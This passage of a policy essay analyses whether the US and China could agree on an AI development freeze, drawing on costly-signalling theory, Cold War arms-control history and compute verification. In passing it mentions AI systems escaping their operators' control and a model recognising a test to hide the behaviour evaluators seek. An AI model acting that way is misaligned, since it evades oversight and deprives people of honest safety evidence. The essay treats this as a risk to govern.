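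Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details. The Center for American Progress goes further and wants the United States and China to publish research on alignment and control, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and stop them when they don't. The center thinks the United States might benefit from publishing even if China published nothing. Such research can also show why current safeguards fail, so it would provide some evidence of the danger as well as part of the remedy.

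The trade-off is hardest for states with no frontier laboratory. India or Brazil can test a powerful model without permission only if a company has released its weights, but then criminals can download it too. A freeze that also restricted open models to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would make those states more dependent on what the United States and China told them.

### From a shared danger to a freeze

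Two governments can agree that a risk exists but disagree about how large it is. Suppose tests of its own models lead a trailing state to believe there is a 67% chance that advanced AI can escape control. If it thinks a race would then have a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, the overall risk is about 20%, enough for it to accept a freeze that leaves it in a tolerable second place. If it instead thinks people would usually regain control, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, the overall risk is only about 3%, and the same test results don't support the freeze.

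Americans disagree at least as widely. In the same month that Trump called fears of extinction a hoax, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at 10%, according to ABC News. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited by the Center for American Progress, has also found that Chinese writers use "loss of control" in many different senses, so a joint statement against it could hide a disagreement about what the two governments want to prevent.

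Agreement on the danger doesn't settle the remedy either. The GCSP piece lists four dangers that governments widely recognise: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't reliably control. The first three are mainly forms of misuse, which governments can address partly by restricting who may use a model. The fourth provides the strongest argument for a freeze, but the piece calls it the most debated. It finds governments converging on testing before release and rapid reporting of incidents, neither of which requires anyone to stop development.

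The July incidents fit this more modest approach too. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, improved their safeguards and largely carried on. A Chinese regulator could reasonably conclude that companies can fix such failures as they occur. Evidence for a freeze would have to show, for example, that escapes continue after repeated repairs, or that capabilities improve faster than the methods for controlling them. It would also have to show that researchers could use the extra time to make AI safer.

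Advocates reply that a government that waits for such evidence may get it too late. The International AI Safety Report calls this the evidence dilemma, because early measures may turn out to be unnecessary while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. A trailing state faces this dilemma too, but it has more to lose than the leader from acting early, because an unnecessary freeze would deprive it of the chance to catch up.

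The two governments could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on what would count as proof. The Center for American Progress recommended that they define a "genuine security threat" that would require them to slow down, starting with a narrow definition and expanding it later. If they tied the definition to particular test results, each could look for those results in its own models, and China would not have to decide during a crisis whether to believe an American warning. A government that did not want to slow down could still test carelessly, or avoid testing the models most likely to fail. Joint testing would make this harder, but a model that recognised the test could still hide the behaviour both governments were looking for.

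## What self-restraint by the leader could be believed

Even if two governments agreed about the danger, the trailing one could suspect that the leader wanted a freeze in order to stay ahead. The leader can't remove this suspicion with assurances, because a government protecting its lead would give the same ones. It has to do something that such a government would rather avoid.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

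Political scientists call this a costly signal, an act burdensome enough to deter an insincere party but not a sincere one. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A government sinks costs when it pays for something up front, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it exposes itself to a later penalty for breaking its word, usually from voters at home. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also creates a greater risk of war.

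An AI leader would sink costs by abandoning a half-finished training run. It would lose the money already spent, but it could start another run a month later. It would tie its hands by passing a law that let courts punish any company that exceeded a limit. Such a law would last longer, but only until legislators changed it. Countries can withdraw even from treaties, as the United States did in 2002 when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, thirty years after signing it.

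Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a costly signal's credibility depends on how much a dishonest leader would lose by sending it. The signal doesn't have to hurt a sincere leader. A leader that accepted a common ceiling that let others catch up would lose little if it cared only about catastrophe, but a great deal if it cared mainly about its lead.

### How much an act proves

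Suppose a trailing state sees a 20% chance that the leader is sincere, meaning that the leader would choose safety over its lead if it couldn't have both. Suppose also that 80% of sincere leaders and 70% of self-serving ones would take a certain step. Out of 100 possible leaders, 16 sincere ones and 56 self-serving ones would take it. Seeing the leader take the step should therefore raise the state's estimate of sincerity only to 22% (16 out of 72). If only 10% of self-serving leaders would take the step, there would be eight of them instead of 56, and the estimate should rise to 67% (16 out of 24).

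A trailing state can also learn from a refusal. If the leader refuses the act that few self-serving leaders would take, the estimated probability that it is sincere should fall from 20% to about 5%. If it refuses the other act, the estimate should fall only to 14%. A trailing state can therefore learn a lot by asking for something demanding, provided most sincere leaders would agree to it.

### Why the first step has to be the right size

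Sincere leaders may also refuse, because restraint is dangerous if the other side exploits it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present a version of his model with these payoffs:

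| What the state wants | Both cooperate | It cheats a partner who cooperates | Both compete | Its partner cheats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Advantage | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

If the two states meet only once, a state that wants security should cooperate only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to want security too. If each state puts that chance at 20%, they would race even if both wanted security.

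Kydd's solution is two rounds, with the smaller issue first. Let t be each state's trust in the other, and let α be the size of the first round relative to the second. A state that wants advantage gets 2αt on average by cheating at once, and α(2t − 1) + 2t by cooperating first and cheating later. It therefore cheats in the first round, and so reveals itself, if α is at least 2t. A state that wants security gets α(3t − 1) + 2t by cooperating and αt by holding back, so it risks cooperating if α is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t).

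At 20% trust, the first step should therefore be worth between 40% and about 67% as much as the main agreement. If it is worth less, a self-serving state may take the step to deceive the other side, and if it is worth more, a sincere state may not dare to take it. At 5% trust, the range shrinks to between 10% and 11%. Some step always works in theory, which is why Kydd is optimistic, but real governments can't measure each other's payoffs and would be lucky to choose a step within so narrow a range. For an AI freeze, an exchange of incident reports is probably too small a step and a permanent worldwide halt too large. A six-month limit on the largest training runs in both countries might be about right.

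Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for up to a dollar in the main round. They told each player their own payoffs and the chance that their partner wanted security, which was a third, a half or two-thirds. They varied the value of the first round from a fifth to twice that of the second.

Costlier signals were stronger evidence of what a player wanted. The share of first-round cooperators who wanted security rose from under 60% when that round was smallest to nearly 85% when it was largest. Pairs in which both players wanted security cooperated most often in the second round when the first was medium-sized.

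But trust was harder to build than Kydd's model predicts. Among pairs in which both players wanted security but started with the lowest trust, between 60% and 80% ended up in conflict even after a medium-sized first round. The researchers had chosen conditions to favour cooperation. Governments have more to lose than students, and they don't know the true odds. The trailing state in the example also starts with less trust than any of the players had.

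Yoder's later article identifies shifting power as another obstacle. A government may behave well while others can still hurt it, then stop behaving well once it is stronger. If America's compute advantage leads to faster research as AI improves, as Parrack expects, American restraint in 2026 is weak evidence of what the United States would do in 2030.

### Who believes a costly signal

These calculations also assume that people update their beliefs impartially, which *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) disputes. In its survey experiments, Americans more readily accepted costly signals that fit what they already believed and looked for reasons to dismiss those that didn't. In the earlier example, an impartial observer thought only 10% of self-serving leaders would perform the demanding act. A Chinese hardliner might assume half of them would perform it as a trick. His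 estimate of the probability that the leader is sincere would then rise from 20% to only 29%.

People may also give hostile acts more weight than friendly ones. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, respondents saw the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If Chinese officials react the same way, one new restriction on chips could outweigh months of restraint in American laboratories. However, the respondents were ordinary Americans, and officials in Beijing may have better information or stronger prejudices.

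Policymakers may judge a rival's reassurance by the political risk its leaders take rather than by its cost. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, a study of the Cold War, argues that policymakers believe a reassurance when the rival's leaders risk their own political position by giving up some control over domestic politics. By this standard, an American president who slowed AI at a company's request would persuade few people. President Trump has stressed winning the AI race, so he would take a larger political risk if he signed a binding limit.

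### Nixon's renunciation and Gorbachev's moratorium

Two leaders in the Cold War stopped weapons activities before their rivals had agreed to do the same. In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. His advisers thought the weapons had little military value for a country with a large nuclear arsenal, and worried that poorer countries could make them cheaply. A self-serving leader might well have made the same choice, because the United States gave up little and a worldwide ban would deny weaker states a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons.

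Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons helped to bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and which more than 180 states have joined. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and thought the Americans were only hiding their work better. The United States had in fact stopped, but the convention had no inspections, so it couldn't easily prove this or discover that the Soviet Union was cheating.

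The other leader was the Soviet Union's Mikhail Gorbachev, who stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and could easily pause testing.

The administration had a point about the original pause, which was due to last less than five months. But Gorbachev extended it several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests, and he resumed testing only in February 1987. Each extension increased the Soviet sacrifice and so made the moratorium more convincing. In 1986 he also let scientists working with a private American group set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, although Soviet governments had long resisted foreign monitoring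 because they saw it as a cover for spying.

The moratorium failed in its immediate aim because the United States never joined it. Gorbachev made larger concessions afterwards. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side inspected the other's sites. A year later Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops. By then Reagan had said that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another era. Kydd uses Gorbachev's policy to illustrate his theory, and the sequence resembles a series of increasingly costly signals. Gorbachev had other reasons to make cuts, including a failing economy, but his willingness to make unequal ones was hard to explain as a plan for military advantage.

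To restrain AI, an American president would have to hold back a technology in which the country is clearly ahead and which is still improving quickly. Neither Nixon nor Gorbachev did that. Nixon gave up a weapon that the United States hardly needed, and Gorbachev led a country that was falling behind economically.

### Whether restraint wins support

The longest-running argument about self-restraint by leading states concerns nuclear disarmament. Supporters of the "linkage hypothesis" think that states without nuclear weapons will do more to stop the spread of these weapons if the nuclear powers make progress towards disarming. Critics reply that states decide whether to seek the bomb for other reasons, mainly threats in their own region.

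Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for non-proliferation, but that progress on disarmament won't solve the problem alone. In a summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, he called the likely effect "modest". He examined possible causes, including security, bargaining, norms, domestic politics and psychology, and asked how each could create or prevent a link between disarmament and non-proliferation. He found that no single argument covers every country. For instance, regional threats may make great-power disarmament irrelevant to some states, but one of those powers can itself be the regional threat. Knopf notes that Indian elites often cite China's nuclear programme as a reason why India needed the bomb.

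Knopf thinks resentment of unfair treatment, which Tannenwald also described, is the strongest reason to expect a link. If an AI leader showed no restraint, some states might therefore refuse to sign a freeze, and others might sign but decline to share intelligence or punish smugglers.

According to Knopf, states without nuclear weapons judge the nuclear powers' restraint less by the number of weapons they hold than by policies that show whether they intend to keep their arsenals forever. American officials, by contrast, point to the large cuts since the Cold War. Knopf thought the United States would send an especially strong signal by ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which it signed in 1996 but has never ratified. An American government could make the same mistake with AI if it offered slower training runs as proof of restraint while China was judging it by its chip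 controls.

Sceptics include Christopher Ford, the former American official who defended unfair but effective non-proliferation. He writes in New Paradigms Forum's *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?* that proliferation problems generally worsened over two decades in which the superpowers' arsenals shrank. Knopf could answer that the cuts were not what other states had asked for, and that nobody knows how much proliferation there would have been without them, but this reply makes Knopf's hypothesis difficult to test.

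In 2009 a congressional commission, quoted by Reif (2013), doubted that American nuclear cuts would have any positive effect on countries like Iran and North Korea, but thought that other countries might withhold support for non-proliferation if the nuclear powers did nothing more to reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons. By analogy, American restraint on AI might do little to sway a Chinese government determined to win the race but still persuade India, Brazil or France to help enforce a freeze.

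### Five acts an AI leader could take

The table below applies the calculation to five possible acts by the United States, starting each time from a 20% chance that the leader is sincere. The probabilities are guesses meant to show how the acts differ.

| Act | Sincere leaders who would take it | Self-serving leaders who would take it | Estimate if the leader acts | Estimate if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
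| Embed outside evaluators in companies | 80% | 60% | 25% | 11% |
| Adopt a binding domestic limit first | 60% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Open its own data centres to foreign inspectors | 50% | 15% | 45% | 13% |
| Withhold its strongest unreleased systems from military and research use | 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |
| Ease chip controls in exchange for verified limits | 30% | 3% | 71% | 15% |

Embedding evaluators is the easiest of these acts to arrange. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to this first step of his plan whether or not other companies follow. An outside team, such as METR, would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

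The arrangement would make a false safety claim riskier, but it would not by itself slow anyone down. A company might also accept it just to impress customers or avoid stricter regulation. A commitment by Anthropic is evidence of Anthropic's intentions, but a trailing state mostly needs to know the American government's. Evaluators would provide stronger evidence if the law required them at every frontier company, if some came from countries outside the American alliance system, and if they could publish findings that embarrassed the government.

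A domestic limit would be stronger evidence because it would restrain the leader before anyone else had promised anything. It could bind the government if courts enforced it and a president couldn't suspend it alone. Unlike most international gestures, a limit that prevents accidents in California benefits Americans whatever China does. That makes it less risky for sincere leaders, so more of them would adopt it.

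Washington is still far from such a limit. According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), companies would first have to agree on what to limit, such as model capabilities, compute for research, or how they divide resources between research and customers. Someone would then have to check compliance, and the government would have to remove legal obstacles to coordination and impose the standard on companies that refused it. Leicht adds that one major developer outside the agreement could leave the risk to the world almost as high as before.

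What the limit proved would also depend on its details. A ceiling above anything American companies planned to build would not require them to give anything up. An exemption for military projects would leave out the work that worries a rival most. China should pay most attention to whether the limit would stay in force as the American lead shrank, because under Amodei's plan, how far companies slowed down would depend on the size of that lead.

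Foreign inspection of American data centres would reassure a trailing state about both American compliance and American motives. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could make large unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide by working alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, questioning them, and examining the equipment. But inspectors might also learn trade secrets or find weaknesses that hackers could use, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that cooperation between rivals carries risks. Even a sincere government has reason to fear espionage, so an American refusal would be weaker evidence of bad faith than Chinese officials might think. The United States could start with inspectors from neutral countries, or with a few data centres that handle no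 military work.

A leader that refrained from using its strongest unreleased systems would be giving up advantage for safety. Many AI systems are most valuable to a government or company before outsiders can use them. A leader that kept such a system out of its armed forces and didn't let it help build the next model would give up what a self-serving leader wants from the race. When OpenAI cancelled the release of a model in September over safety concerns, a rival had little reason to feel safer, because a developer can still use a model internally without selling it.

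Outsiders can see that a company has released a model much more easily than they can see that an army isn't using it. A copy of a model fits on a few storage devices, which a government could keep in a secret facility. Unless it accepted unusually intrusive checks, a self-serving leader could claim to be withholding a system while secretly using it. The 5% in the table would then be far too low. If half of self-serving leaders would make this false claim, hearing the claim should lower the estimate to about 17%.

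China could easily check whether the United States had eased chip controls, because it would receive the chips. Easing them would also answer the complaint that the United States combines appeals for safety with controls aimed at China. But many sincere leaders would hesitate, since more chips in China could mean more dangerous training runs. For that reason, the table gives a sincere leader only a 30% chance of easing the controls. A more cautious leader could release chips in stages as China accepted limits on training, and send them to data centres that inspectors could monitor.

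A trailing state would still have to work out why the controls had changed. Yoder points out that reassurance often fails because the receiver can't tell which issue motivated the act. American chip designers would like to sell to China, and in 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell some chips there in return for a share of the revenue. Such a deal suggests more interest in money than in safety. Relaxing controls only in exchange for verified limits would make the safety motive more plausible. Washington's most recent move, in November, was instead to tighten the controls.

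### When restraint is too cheap to prove anything

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States has room to slow down. In the slowdown he describes, companies would slow frontier research but continue to deploy AI. He thinks this might cause no delay, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

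He also estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could therefore use some of its lead for safety and security, then match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute. Or it could put twice as much compute into research as China does, increase its lead, and use the remaining compute for safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had already argued in 2025 that safety measures would hardly affect the American lead, partly because the United States has more compute.

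Parrack wants to convince Americans who worry about national security, and his argument gives them a good reason to support pacing. But it weakens pacing as a signal to China. If the United States can slow its research and still increase its lead, a self-serving American government might slow down too. An act that 80% of sincere leaders and 70% of self-serving ones would take raises the trailing state's estimate that the leader is sincere by only two percentage points.

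If American and British critics of pacing are right, pacing would be a much better signal of self-restraint. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the British magazine UnHerd, Leavy (2026) argues that the way to win the AI race is either to create the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or to reach superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan would endanger both. Developers can't inspect and recall open-weight models, because anyone may download and change them, and China already leads in making them. He reports that people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months.

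If a self-serving American government agreed with Leavy, it would rarely slow down. Suppose the chance that it would do so fell from 70% to 20%. If China then saw the United States slow down, its estimate of the chance that the American government is not self-serving should rise from 20% to 50%. This inference depends on how much American leaders think they are giving up, even if they are wrong. Advocates therefore face a tradeoff, because the more they persuade Washington that pacing sacrifices little, the less China can infer from it about American motives.

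Refusing to slow down can count against a leader even when slowing down would sacrifice little. *America First* points out that the supposed need for global coordination assumes China might otherwise overtake the United States. It asks whether the United States could slow down alone, as the only country able to produce a frontier model. If so, almost any sincere leader would do it. Suppose 90% of sincere leaders and 70% of self-serving ones would slow down alone. Slowing down would then raise the trailing state's estimate that the leader is sincere only from 20% to 24%, but refusing would lower it to about 8%. However, a sincere leader that accepted Leavy's argument might also refuse, so China would have to know which argument American officials accepted.

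An American government could make pacing more convincing by making a sacrifice that Parrack's version avoids. It could cap the AI it deploys as well as its research, or agree in advance that its lead would shrink. Either concession would probably make the policy harder to pass in Washington. It might also be unnecessary for safety, since a slowdown without it can prevent an accident just as well.

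### What the trailing state must show

The United States also has reason to doubt China. A Chinese government that only wanted to catch up would also welcome an American slowdown and praise safety, while secretly continuing to develop AI. Kydd's model applies to both sides, so China would have to reassure the United States with steps that such a government would be reluctant to take.

China can already show that it can regulate AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it has adopted the world's most extensive and detailed AI rules over the past four years without dramatically slowing innovation. The rules require developers to register and test models, so officials already have a system they could adapt to a freeze. But a government can regulate its companies strictly and still want to win the AI race. If the rules hardly slowed innovation, China gave up little by adopting them, so they are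 weak evidence that it would restrain itself.

Some harder steps would address the American suspicions directly. China could declare its largest data centres, including those that use smuggled chips, and let inspectors in. It could stop its companies from distilling American models without permission, and halt its most advanced training runs on the same day the United States halts its own. A trailing state that planned to catch up secretly would lose a lot by taking any of these steps, although China would lose less by halting a run if the American model it hoped to match was months ahead.

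In Leicht and Singer's article, Singer suggests that China's refusal to slow down probably reflects the present rivalry, and that Beijing may reconsider as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If so, the United States might get a more useful response by waiting for such evidence before asking for the largest steps, though smaller reciprocal steps could start earlier.

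The two sides' steps should be of roughly equal value, though they don't have to be identical. The United States might open one data centre while China declares its smuggled chips, and then each might accept a temporary training limit. A side that moved first with a much larger step would mostly be testing whether the other would take advantage of it. States such as India and Brazil need to give much less proof of restraint, since they have no frontier laboratories that could race ahead in secret.

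### How far verification can replace trust

Inspection reduces the trust an agreement needs. In the one-round version of Kydd's model, a state that wanted security cooperated only if its trust was above 50%. Suppose inspectors have a probability q of catching a cheat early enough for both sides to go back to competing, with no gain or loss to either. A state that wants security should then cooperate if its trust exceeds (1 − q)/2. That threshold is 20% if inspectors succeed 60% of the time, and 5% if they succeed 90% of the time.

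Good inspection can keep even a self-serving leader from cheating. In the same model, a state that wants advantage gets a value of 2 from cheating a cooperative partner and 1 from cooperating. Once inspectors have more than a 50% chance of catching the cheating in time, that state does better by cooperating. The trailing state can then rely on the leader's fear of discovery and needs to know much less about the leader's motives.

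Engineers are developing tools to verify such restraint. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo gives examples of claims that outsiders might check. A data centre's operator might have to prove that it was running existing models and not training new ones, that it was running a particular model that had passed certain tests, or that a training run was using only agreed code and data. Ideally, inspectors would confirm these claims without seeing customers' data or the model itself.

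Amodo is building a trial system for a rack of advanced Nvidia chips. Devices on the network record what goes in and out, and a trusted computer can repeat some of the work to check whether the results match. Lucid Computing, a start-up, lets a government-funded team attack verification devices attached to its servers and publish the results, including failures. Both companies want to develop or sell such tools, so they have an interest in saying that the tools can work. Singer is more cautious and calls the science of verification "nascent", and it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

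These tools would work better for some limits than for others. Inspectors might confirm that a known data centre wasn't training a large model, but they would also have to look for undeclared data centres. They would find better training methods even harder to detect, so the leader could secretly extend its advantage even under a verified compute limit.

Verification also gives little evidence of what the leader will do later. A leader that complied perfectly for two years could still withdraw once it had safer methods or a larger lead, and inspectors could only report that it had left. *Trust or verification?*, a study of the INF Treaty by Wheeler, Baker and Considine, refers in its subtitle to "accepting vulnerability". The United States and the Soviet Union had inspectors at each other's missile sites, but each still had to accept some risk of being cheated. The treaty lasted until 2019,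 when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

Trust in verification also depends on who makes the instruments. American companies design the best AI chips, so if the monitoring system were built into those chips, China would have to trust American hardware to show whether the United States was keeping its promise. China could also distrust software that only American engineers had examined. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification, which could bring in states other than the two main rivals. When American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, each side brought its own equipment. AI inspectors would probably need the same right, along with enough time to take the other side's devices apart.
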